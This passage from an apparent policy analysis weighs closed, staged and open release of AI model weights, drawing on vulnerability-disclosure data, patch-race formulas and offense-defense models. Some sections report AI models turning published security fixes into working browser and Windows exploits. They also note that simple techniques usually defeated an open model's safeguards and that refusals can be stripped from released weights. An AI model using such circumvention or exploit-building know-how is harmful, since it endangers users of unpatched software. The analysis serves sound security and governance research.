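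Delay might also affect some defenders more than others. Several experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed warned that legitimacy checks favor well-known institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. A lab in a poorer country could face an outbreak before others do and still be the last to get the tool. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, and one interviewee wanted a person rather than an automated check to make the decisions.

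Vetting also does little to stop an insider, since a malicious scientist at a respected laboratory would pass most of these checks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations of biological risk have covered trusted-access programs less consistently than public access, even though approved users may get a model with fewer safeguards.

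## Whether fixes reach users before attackers catch up

If a closed-only window of a few months helps defenders anywhere, it should help them in cybersecurity, because a programmer can sometimes repair a software flaw in an afternoon, while a vaccine can take most of a year. The best test so far is the period between the restricted launch of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

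Anthropic launched Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 by August 29, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). The window between the two was therefore about 144 days.

Both dates are approximate boundaries. Anthropic's count of flaws goes back to November 2025, so some of the defensive work began before the launch. GLM-5.3 was in the same range as Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but Barry places it six to seven months behind closed models on a wider set of hacking tests, so attackers had not caught up at everything.

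### From a finding to an installed fix

When a model flags a flaw, somebody has to reproduce it and judge how serious it is, a step called triage. Somebody then has to report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers write and release a fix, which protects users only once they install it.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22, about six weeks into the window, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 candidate flaws. It rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the two most serious grades.

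Six outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those serious candidates. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them.

The number is low partly because Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and most of that time was still left. Anthropic had probably also missed some fixes that maintainers didn't announce. But several maintainers said they were badly short of people, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably leaves out flaws that nobody had patched yet, so the real average is probably longer.

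Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its open-source findings at every severity level. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May counts for a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Garrity (2026) examined the program for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written in September, just after the window closed.

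| | May 22 | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,550 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |

At the end of the window, maintainers had patched about one in six of the flaws they knew about. Two months later the share had fallen to one in eight, because Anthropic had doubled the number of reports while the number of patches had grown by only half. Some of the newer reports were too recent for anyone to have acted on them.

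The longest queue is earlier in the process, where candidate vulnerabilities await review. On October 8, Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates in six months. At that rate, the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years. By November 2, it had nearly 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only a few hundred more.

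Reporting is also slow. Of the 6,009 flaws that reviewers had confirmed by November, Anthropic had reported 1,862 to maintainers. It sent another 3,225 findings without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers asked for them. Maintainers get these findings sooner but have to work out which ones are real.

Anthropic counted the 629 flaws as patched when maintainers released fixes, and it warns that users may not have installed them. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker create a fake bank website that looked legitimate. After wolfSSL's maintainers fixed the library, the makers of those devices still had to put the new version into their own updates and get them to customers.

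### Two counts that disagree

Along with the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a ledger with one coded entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Once Anthropic publishes a flaw's details, outsiders can check them against the coded entry. In September, Garrity found that the ledger listed only 202 flaws as fixed, while the dashboard listed 421. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger partly with AI and had not checked it carefully enough.

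The mismatch between the ledger and the dashboard had grown by November 2, and its cause is still unclear. The ledger had reached only 217, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), while the dashboard had reached 629. Anthropic usually keeps a flaw's details private for about 45 days after a patch, but if that delay explained the mismatch, the ledger should have caught up with most of the 421 by then.

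Which count is right makes little difference here. By early September, maintainers had fixed 0.8% of the 26,153 candidates according to the ledger, or 1.6% according to the dashboard.

Both percentages make the program look worse than it was. Most of the candidates had never reached a maintainer, so nobody could have fixed them. Some didn't need fixing. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, but maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. By November Anthropic had also marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public figures cover only open-source software. If Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs a flaw in its own products, neither the dashboard nor the ledger includes it.

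### Companies that fix their own code

The missing part may be the larger one. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22, mostly in software they controlled. Anthropic doesn't say how many they had fixed, but some individual results suggest they were working quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release.

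Companies outside the program also patched flaws quickly. In the spring Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. Within three weeks, customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model that required no special permission. By the dashboard's count, open-source maintainers took until November to patch 629 flaws, even though a stronger model had found many of them.

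Anthropic attributes most of this difference to ownership. A company's engineers can check a finding against code they know, write the fix and approve it themselves. A report of an open-source flaw usually has to go from Anthropic to an outside reviewer and then to a volunteer, who may have a full-time job and dozens of other reports to read.

Fixes can also be easier for companies to install. A bank that repairs its own website protects every customer as soon as it updates its servers, while volunteers who repair a software library have to rely on thousands of other organizations to install the new version.

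The comparison has weaknesses. Anthropic sells Claude Security, and it doesn't say how serious the 2,100 flaws were or how many companies fixed them. Thousands of engineers fixing minor flaws would be less impressive than a small team fixing dangerous ones. But Anthropic's own experience supports the same conclusion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company says it fixed over 18,000 issues in its internal systems, almost 30 times the number of open-source patches on its dashboard.

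### The chance of a head start

Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders win this kind of race. Selected defenders get the model at time zero, but they gain protection only when they finish deploying it. Deployment takes a random amount of time, with a rate of μ per year and an average of 1/μ years. Sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, and the public release comes at a fixed time, τ. Defenders have a head start only if they finish before both the release and the attackers' discovery of a substitute.

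Suppose the defenders finish at time t. The probability density of their finishing then is μe^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute is e^(−λt). If the two waits are independent, we can multiply these terms and add up the result for every t from zero to τ:

∫ μe^(−μt) × e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if there were no public release. The part in parentheses is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release.

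The window from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 gives a τ of 0.4 years. Commey's example uses a λ of 0.95 and a μ of 2.5, which means that defenders take just under five months on average. The formula then gives

2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−1.38)) = 0.54

If defenders take two years on average, μ is 0.5 and the chance falls to

0.5/1.45 × (1 − e^(−0.58)) = 0.15

So the same window gives fast defenders slightly better than even odds and slow ones about a one-in-seven chance. The next table adds a group that takes one year and shows the effect of doubling the window.

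| Defenders' average time to deploy | Window of 0.4 years | Window of 0.8 years | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 5 months (μ = 2.5) | 54% | 68% | 72% |
| 1 year (μ = 1) | 28% | 41% | 51% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 15% | 24% | 34% |

For the slowest group, doubling the window raises the chance from 15% to 24%, but doubling the group's speed raises it to 28%. Under this formula, doubling speed always helps more, because a longer window also gives attackers more time to find a substitute.

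Commey assumes that the developer decides the date of the public release. In 2026 the window ended when a different company published a different model, on a date that nobody could have known in April. If we treat that release as a random event with an average wait of 0.4 years, it adds a rate of 2.5 per year to the attackers' side. The chance that fixes reach users first becomes μ/(μ + λ + 2.5), which is 42% for the fast defenders and 13% for the slowest. Defenders who can't tell how long they have are worse off than the first calculation suggests.

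The formula treats each deployment as one event that either happens in time or doesn't. Commey acknowledges that it leaves out fixes that don't work, uneven rollout and leaks from the selected defenders. It also doesn't count the protection gained by defenders outside the program who find their own substitute during the window, such as the companies that used Opus 4.7.

Nobody has measured μ for real defenders, but the dashboard allows a rough estimate for open-source software. At Commey's slow rate of 0.5, defenders would finish 18% of deployments within 0.4 years if attackers played no part. By early September, maintainers had patched about 1.6% of candidates. Some of those candidates were not real flaws, and Anthropic found others too late for anyone to fix them by then. Still, the gap is so large that open-source repair, measured from when a model finds a flaw, was probably slower than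 Commey's slow rate. Companies that patched their own code within weeks probably exceeded Commey's fast rate.

### Deadlines for disclosing flaws

Security researchers faced a similar timing problem long before AI could find software flaws. Someone who finds a flaw can publish it immediately, which warns users but also informs attackers. Keeping it secret gives the software's maker time to write a patch, but an attacker may find the same flaw in the meantime.

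Arora, Telang and Xu worked out how long a discoverer should keep a software flaw private to minimize overall harm. Commey notes that a closed-only window for selected defenders has the same structure. Deployment by the defenders corresponds to the maker's patch, and an attacker finding a substitute model corresponds to an attacker rediscovering the flaw.

Other people may find the same flaws independently. Garrity identified 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Somebody else had presumably found at least some of them while Anthropic's reports were in the queue, and an attacker could have done the same.

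In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, a company usually patches later than would be best for society because its customers bear much of the harm from an attack. A publication deadline makes the company patch sooner. Anthropic sets a 90-day deadline of this kind and plans to allow only 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes.

A deadline helps if the maintainer could work faster but has other priorities. If a volunteer already has more reports than they have time to handle, a 30-day limit could lead Anthropic to publish more flaws before anyone has fixed them. But the case for long secrecy is weaker when attackers can search for flaws with a downloaded model, because they are more likely to find the same ones. A shorter deadline therefore makes more sense after August 2026 than before, but mainly for software maintained by paid staff.

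The theory fits the AI window less well in one respect. A researcher who discovers a flaw can choose when to publish it and wait longer if a patch is nearly ready, but Anthropic could not control when GLM-5.3 was released.

### How a fix can help attackers

Attackers can also study a published fix and use what they learn to attack machines that don't have it yet. The time between a fix becoming visible and users receiving it is called the patch gap.

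With open-source software, attackers can often see a fix before users can install it. Mozilla adds fixes to Firefox's public source code before releasing them, and describes them as ordinary improvements so that they don't attract attention. This may not work for long. KIberblick reported that in August somebody scanned one maintainer's security fix ten minutes after it appeared.

Turning a fix into an attack used to take scarce experts weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much Anthropic's models shorten that time. In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry ran a related experiment for Epoch AI with GLM-5.3 (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026).

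| | Anthropic, Firefox | Anthropic, Windows | Epoch AI, Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview (closed) | Mythos Preview (closed) | GLM-5.3 (open weights) |
| Starting point | 18 fixes, with source code | 21 fixes, without source code | Public information on six Firefox versions |
| What counted as success | Running any code, outside the full browser | Going from a limited account to full control | A web page that steals a file from a visitor |
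| Successes | 8 of 18 | 8 of 21 | 6 of 6 |
| Cost of each success | – | About $2,000 | About $1,000 |

In Anthropic's Firefox test, each model worked without internet access and received a fix to the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, along with copies of that part from before and after the fix. A successful exploit had to read a secret from a protected file on the old copy and fail on the new one. Mythos Preview wrote eight exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8, the best public model in the test, wrote two with its safeguards off. Fixes appeared in Mozilla's source code a median of 19 days before the release containing them.

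Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, so the models had to work from the finished programs and Microsoft's short public notices. Mythos Preview still crashed the system with 18 of the 21 flaws and took complete control with eight. An attacker would already need a limited account on the machine to use any of these flaws. Xiao and colleagues compared the model's speed with that of Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates for organizations. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organization's machines and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

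Ament and colleagues attacked the whole browser. For each of the six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, they gave GLM-5.3 simple tools, up to 48 hours and only the information that was public on release day. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and it chose the flaws and planned the attack without further help. The fastest success took 12 hours. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building the test, so the first attack cost much more than the later ones.

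The six successes are not entirely independent. Against the newest versions, the model needed both a flaw from the patch gap and a second flaw that nobody had published. According to KIberblick, it found the same second flaw on every attempt. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27, which should make the attack harder to repeat.

The same method failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. But the failure shows that a method that can attack one browser cheaply won't necessarily do the same to another.

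These experiments suggest that a slow repair leaves users less time to install the fix before attackers can exploit the flaw. If maintainers published a fix in May, most attackers had no model that could quickly turn it into an exploit, and users had about three months to install it before GLM-5.3 arrived. If they publish it in November, an attacker can start turning it into an exploit the same day. On November 2, maintainers had more than 4,400 reported flaws that Anthropic did not know to be patched. Each fix they publish will also show attackers where the flaw is.

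Leaving the flaws unfixed would be worse, because attackers can find some of them on their own. The danger is greatest where updates are slow. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but KIberblick reports that Epoch's researchers were especially worried about routers and phones, which can wait weeks or months for a fix.

So far, there is little sign that attackers have used the flaws Anthropic found. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. But companies don't notice every attack, and most of Anthropic's findings are still secret.

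### What held defenders back

In open-source software, defenders mainly lacked people. Anthropic had the model from the start but still could not check most of the bugs the model found. Maintainers received free reports from one of the strongest hacking models in the world, and some asked for fewer. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* made the same point in October, when Anthropic opened its programs to more defenders.

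Publishing Mythos Preview's weights in April would probably have made this queue longer. More people could have searched the same projects, and their reports would have gone to the same volunteers.

The best counterargument is the experience of the companies that fixed their own code. They were fast partly because the people running the model also understood the software, so they didn't have to wait for an outside reviewer. Giving every maintainer a good model might therefore bring more reviewers as well as more reports. The model could also draft patches, though maintainers would still have to test them.

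Anthropic has begun trying this with OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up. The early evidence is mixed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports they received were not vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. Checking those 19 took time that they could have spent on the other 15. If wider access turns out to help, a hosted model can provide most of it, as Opus 4.7 did for the companies that patched 2,100 flaws.

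Model access mattered more to defenders who had enough staff. Mozilla's engineers fixed over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as they had found with Opus 4.6, although they may also have put more effort into the later search. A similar company outside Glasswing probably left some flaws in its products because it had to use a weaker model. Lack of access also held back investigators whose hosted models refused to help, and organizations that could not send their code or logs to anyone else. Anthropic's figures don't cover any of these groups, so the evidence for a shortage of people comes almost entirely from open-source projects.

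Extra time alone did little for those projects. In the two months after the window closed, maintainers patched about four more flaws a day by the dashboard's count, while Anthropic's models added more than 200 candidates a day to the list.

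## When an equal delay still favors one side

A delay hurts a group more if that group would have used the model effectively. Companies that fixed their own code made good use of the model, but overstretched open-source maintainers mostly could not. An equal delay for a hospital and a criminal gang could therefore reduce harm or increase it, depending on which would have used the model more effectively.

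### Whether a defense exists

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They wrote after OpenAI held back the largest version of its text generator, GPT-2, in 2019. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile, and one of them noted that security researchers often keep a flaw private for only about a month.

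Shevlane and Dafoe thought the debate relied too much on a field in which defense is unusually easy. They asked whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they can use it. The people who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. For a model's weights, that zone includes anyone who can run a model but can't afford to train one, including many defenders and many criminal groups. A model that can do a whole job by itself extends the zone to people with very little skill.

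They also ask how many people will look for a solution, whether one exists and how hard it is to spread. Software fixes are often quick to write and easy to distribute, but other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Some viruses still have no vaccine. A centrifuge design helps a country make a nuclear bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one. Attackers gain more from knowledge like this even if both sides get it on the same day, so an equal delay helps defenders.

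Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. AI can imitate people, so it can exploit social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and no software patch can remove people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects AI-generated material may not solve this, because attackers can run their fakes through it to find the ones it misses.

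Their argument fits fraud better than hacking, since a hacking model mainly exploits software flaws, which defenders can often fix. Saxe expected criminals to fine-tune open models to run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. But the same weights can be used for both fraud and hacking, so a delay could hold back software repairs, where release might favor defenders, as well as scams, where release probably favors attackers.

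### How the balance shifts with effort

Even for software flaws, the balance depends on how hard both sides are searching. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modeled the search for "zero-days", which are flaws that attackers have found and defenders haven't. Suppose a program contains N flaws. Attackers spend A units of effort and defenders spend D, and each unit finds one flaw at random. If defenders fix every flaw they find, the expected number of zero-days is

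A × (N − D)/N

until one side has found everything. The fraction is the chance that defenders missed any particular flaw. This is what happens in a program with 100 flaws:

| Flaws defenders have found | Zero-days if attackers search equally hard | Attacker effort needed to expect one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | about 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | Impossible |

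When both sides get better tools, attackers benefit at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws. As the tools keep improving, the advantage shifts to defenders, who eventually find nearly all the flaws an attacker could use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling" and compare it to building a wall along a border. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so extending it along the whole border more than doubles its value.

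The pattern depends on defenders fixing what they find. If they fix only a share p of those flaws, the expected number of zero-days becomes A × (N − pD)/N. With equal effort on both sides and p below one half, that number keeps rising until both sides have found every flaw. Open-source maintainers had patched about one in six of the flaws reported to them when the closed-only window ended. At that rate, once both sides had found all of 100 flaws, attackers could still use about 83. Companies that fix their own code quickly could have a p much closer to one, and their number of zero-days would then eventually fall as both sides kept searching.

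Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume in the basic formula that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. They note that automated tools might find the same flaws as each other more often than people do, which would favor defenders. When Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, for example, it repeatedly found the same unpublished flaw. This supports the objection to delay, because a defender with the attacker's model could find many of the same flaws first. But a stronger hosted model might find them too, along with others.

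The formula also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated searching to favor defenders decisively only if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

Saxe's case for defenders rests on their numbers, computing power and control of the code, which they can check before releasing it. Saxe adds that defenders are already losing, so they have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. The usual reply is that an attacker needs only one flaw. In the table's last column, when defenders have found half the flaws, an attacker can expect to find a zero-day with one twenty-fifth of the defenders' effort. When defenders have found 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has to work about as hard as they do. The advantages Saxe describes therefore become decisive only when defenders have found nearly every flaw. Checking code before release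 may be the most valuable of them, since it removes flaws before anyone outside the company can look for them.

One flaw is rarely enough for a successful attack. Lambert points out that the Firefox exploit worked only if the victim visited the attacker's web page. Many intruders also don't need a new flaw. Saxe lists exposed administrator pages, outdated software and accounts without multi-factor authentication among the problems to fix urgently. An organization can start on all of these without waiting for a better model.

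### The exchange rate

Commey uses α for the harm that one unit of attacker capability causes in a year and β for the harm that one unit of defender capability prevents. Their ratio is ω = α/β. If ω is 2, one unit of capability causes twice as much harm when sophisticated attackers have it as it prevents when defenders do.

Suppose a delay costs each group q units of capability for L years. It prevents αqL of harm by attackers but allows βqL of harm that defenders would have stopped. Leaving everything else aside, an equal delay reduces harm if ω = α/β is above 1 and increases it if ω is below 1. In Commey's main example, defenders lose about 24% more discounted access than attackers, so if the capability is equally useful to both, the delay reduces harm only if ω is above 1.24.

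Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula suggests that ω changes over time. One more unit of attack adds (N − D)/N zero-days and one more unit of defense removes A/N, so

ω = (N − D)/A

In the program with 100 flaws, ω is 9 when each side has found 10 flaws, 1 when each has found 50, and about 0.1 when each has found 90. An equal delay would therefore reduce harm early in the search and increase it later. Slow repairs postpone the point at which delay starts to increase harm. If defenders fix only one in six of the flaws they find, ω is still 11 when each side has found 50.

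Nobody has measured ω for real software. It probably varies a lot between organizations, because a company that can install a fix tonight gets more protection from a model than a factory that updates its machines once a year.

### When release beats control

Holding ω constant, Commey also calculates how fast sophisticated attackers must find substitutes before open release becomes better than controlled access.

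Withholding the weights costs these attackers 1/(λ_S + ρ) discounted years with the capability, where λ_S is the rate at which they find substitutes and ρ is the discount rate. If the capability is worth q_S to them, control prevents this much harm:

αq_S/(λ_S + ρ)

The faster attackers find substitutes, the less harm control prevents. Let G be the net value of release apart from its effect on these attackers. It includes the extra protection defenders would provide and benefits such as privacy and lower costs, minus the harm from opportunistic attackers and the cost of being unable to recall the weights. Release is better when G is larger than the harm control prevents. If G is positive, that happens when

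λ_S > αq_S/G − ρ

The right-hand side is Commey's threshold in a slightly rearranged form.

There is exactly one threshold when G is greater than zero but less than αq_S/ρ, and none otherwise. If G is zero or negative, release does so much damage in other ways that control is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. If G is at least αq_S/ρ, release is better even if those attackers never find a substitute. A state that already has the capability is like an attacker with an infinite λ_S. Withholding the weights prevents none of its attacks, so if it were the only sophisticated attacker, release would be better whenever G was positive.

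The next table applies the formula to the release of a model with its default safeguards. The first row sets α and β to 1 and takes the other values from Commey's main example. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

| Change to the example | Threshold for λ_S, per year | Average wait at the threshold | Better policy at the example's λ_S of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 2.6 years | Release |
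| Attacker capability does twice as much harm (ω = 2) | 1.13 | 11 months | Control |
| Wide participation adds no extra protection | 3.17 | just under 4 months | Control |
| Four times as much opportunistic misuse | None | – | Control |
| Other benefits of release four times as large | None | – | Release |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the attackers' speed alone is not enough to determine which policy is better. Someone who thinks ω is 1 and someone who thinks it is 2 would choose opposite policies, even if they agreed on everything else.

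The third row removes the extra protection that comes from having many different people involved. A volunteer in Brazil may understand a program that no large security firm has ever examined, for instance. Commey calls the strength of this effect η (eta) and shows that a higher η favors release whenever

(1 − f)n_B > n_C × λ_D/(λ_D + ρ)

Here n_B is the share of defenders that open release reaches, n_C is the share that control reaches, λ_D is the rate at which defenders find substitutes, and f is the share of defensive work lost to safeguards. In the example, the left side is 0.87 and the right side is 0.12, so the condition is easily met. Whether η is large in practice is much less certain. Some maintainers who received free reports from Mythos Preview asked for fewer, which suggests that adding participants does not always increase protection. η might be higher if the new participants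 wrote and tested fixes as well as reporting flaws.

Suppose a rival developer's open-weight model, which both sides can use, arrives after six months on average. In the first row's example, the threshold rises from 0.39 to 0.97 because defenders would soon get a model anyway. The attackers' rate also rises, from 0.95 to 2.95, and stays above the threshold, so release is still better. Its advantage may be larger than calculated here, because opportunistic attackers would download the rival's model too and this developer's release would add less harm.

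Shevlane and Dafoe object to this kind of reasoning. If every developer releases a dangerous model because another soon will, they may all do harm that they could have avoided by holding back together. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore want researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. That makes sense for labs that can agree on a rule, but it is less helpful to an American lab that expects a Chinese competitor to publish regardless. A government setting rules for many labs should still consider what happens if they all release.

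### Opportunistic attackers and removable safeguards

The effect on opportunistic attackers can outweigh all of this because they have no other good way to get the capability. In Commey's main example, their misuse causes 0.62 units of harm per year after a release without safeguards. Controlled access prevents 96% of that harm. Safeguards on open weights prevent 62%, even though sophisticated attackers can remove them.

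Safeguards also get in the way of honest users. They are worth keeping in an open release when

(δm − βfd + b_G − b_O)/ρ + I_O − I_G > 0

The first term, δm, is the opportunistic misuse that safeguards prevent. The second, βfd, is the protection lost when safeguards obstruct defenders. The two b terms are the other benefits of release with safeguards (G) and without them (O), and the I terms are the harms from being unable to recall each version.

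With β at 1, the example's safeguards prevent 0.38 units of harm a year. They also reduce protection by 0.20 units and other benefits by 0.06, leaving a net gain of about 0.13 a year before counting the difference in irreversible costs. With that difference included, the safeguards would be worth keeping as long as they prevented at least a third of opportunistic misuse.

Real safeguards might not prevent that much misuse. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards, though the tests don't show how many casual users would try them. An expert can also remove a model's refusals once and publish the altered copy, which a beginner can download as easily as the original. If such copies are easy to find, safeguards could prevent well under a third of misuse.

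The record since GLM-5.3's release provides little evidence of how much harm opportunistic attackers do with open weights. In early autumn, Lambert wrote that even an accidental open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, with more incidents but no sudden jump in risk. On October 30, after "Black October", Lambert still largely agreed but was nervous, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent adjustment. But GLM-5.3's weights had been available for only two months by then, and a rise in reported flaws doesn't show how many attacks took place, who carried them out or which model they used.

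### Weights that nobody can recall

Commey counts the developer's loss of control over published weights as a one-time harm, separate from ordinary misuse to avoid double counting. In the main example, this harm is 0.38 for open weights with safeguards. With ρ at 0.35, that is equivalent to 0.13 units of harm every year from then on.

The example assumes that controlled access causes no such harm, which favors controlled access. Commey acknowledges that a provider could suffer a serious breach, come under political control or fail in a way that affects all its customers at once. Some of that damage could be permanent. For instance, if thieves copied a closed model's weights, its developer could not recall them either.

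Released weights can't be recalled, but how much that matters depends on the danger. A model that is good at finding flaws in today's software becomes less useful to attackers as people repair or replace that software. But if a model could help someone make a new pathogen, it would remain dangerous until people had a defense against that pathogen, which might take years. Release is therefore easier to justify when defenders can expect to catch up.

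### Comparing four policies

Commey then simulates four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. In the simulation, unlike in the threshold formula, harm grows faster as the gap between attackers' and defenders' capability widens.

With the main example's values, the defender-first window scored highest at −1.067, closely followed by release with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scored −1.459 and minimally restricted release scored −1.955. The best window lasted 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed. Open-weight models have recently caught up within months, so no developer could count on keeping a capability exclusive for that long, and Commey advises against treating the length as a recommendation.

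The main test used 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread evenly over ranges that Commey chose. Commey then repeated it with narrower and wider ranges. The table shows how often each policy came out best.

| Best policy | Narrower ranges | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 91.8% together with the next row | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | | 31.3% | 23.7% |
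| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Open weights with safeguards won most often in all three tests, but with the wider ranges they were barely ahead of controlled access.

Commey spread the combinations evenly without claiming that each was equally likely in the real world, so the 43.6% is not the probability that releasing weights with safeguards is the right policy. The defender-first window was best in 642 combinations, but its lead was tiny, less than 0.01 units, in 118 of them.

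How the results change with each input is more informative. The next table compares combinations from the lowest quarter of an input's range with those from the highest quarter.

| Input | Policy | How often it was best, lowest quarter | How often it was best, highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from opportunistic attackers | Controlled access | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Other benefits of release | Controlled access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
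| One-time risks of a closed system | Controlled access | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Sophisticated attackers' speed relative to defenders' | Controlled access | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Extra protection from wide participation | Open weights with safeguards | 26.8% | 60.4% |
| Added permanent loss from releasing without safeguards | Minimally restricted open weights | 11.4% | 2.2% |

The result depends far more on how much harm opportunistic attackers cause than on how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Arguing only about whether states and organized criminals can get around a delay therefore leaves out what may be the most important question. These comparisons also depend on the chosen ranges, and Commey kept some inputs fixed, including the discount rate and the share of defenders each policy reaches.

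Starting from the main example, Commey also tested cases where both groups receive the weights on the same day but need different amounts of time, up to nine months, to use them. Immediate release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only when defenders were faster than sophisticated attackers. A software company with its own servers and engineers might be faster, but a hospital that still has to order a server probably wouldn't be.

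## Release arrangements that could delay attackers more than defenders

A developer can avoid making everyone wait equally by letting some defenders use a model first, publishing only the models that pass its tests, or keeping the weights private and helping particular defenders in an emergency.

### Why the order of access matters

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of a release as a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab decides how many weeks the defender may use a new model before the attacker can. It can also give the model to both at once or to neither.

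The defender and the attacker then race over the same software flaw. The defender has to find it, write a patch, test the patch and ship it, after which users take nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backward from the patch once it is out. Each week a player attempts one step, which succeeds with a probability κ (kappa) that depends on the player's model. A step takes 1/κ weeks on average, so a series of steps takes

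1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + 1/κ₃ + …

For Claude Mythos Preview, κ is 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping takes one week. For a single flaw, leaving out the route through the patch, the formula gives these averages:

| Who has which model | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the older Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
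| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model doubles the attacker's lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks, while giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview barely changed the defender's losses, from 13.8 units to 13.2, but giving the defender early access cut them to 9.5. In this game, an equal delay would therefore make little difference to either side, but a head start would help defenders substantially.

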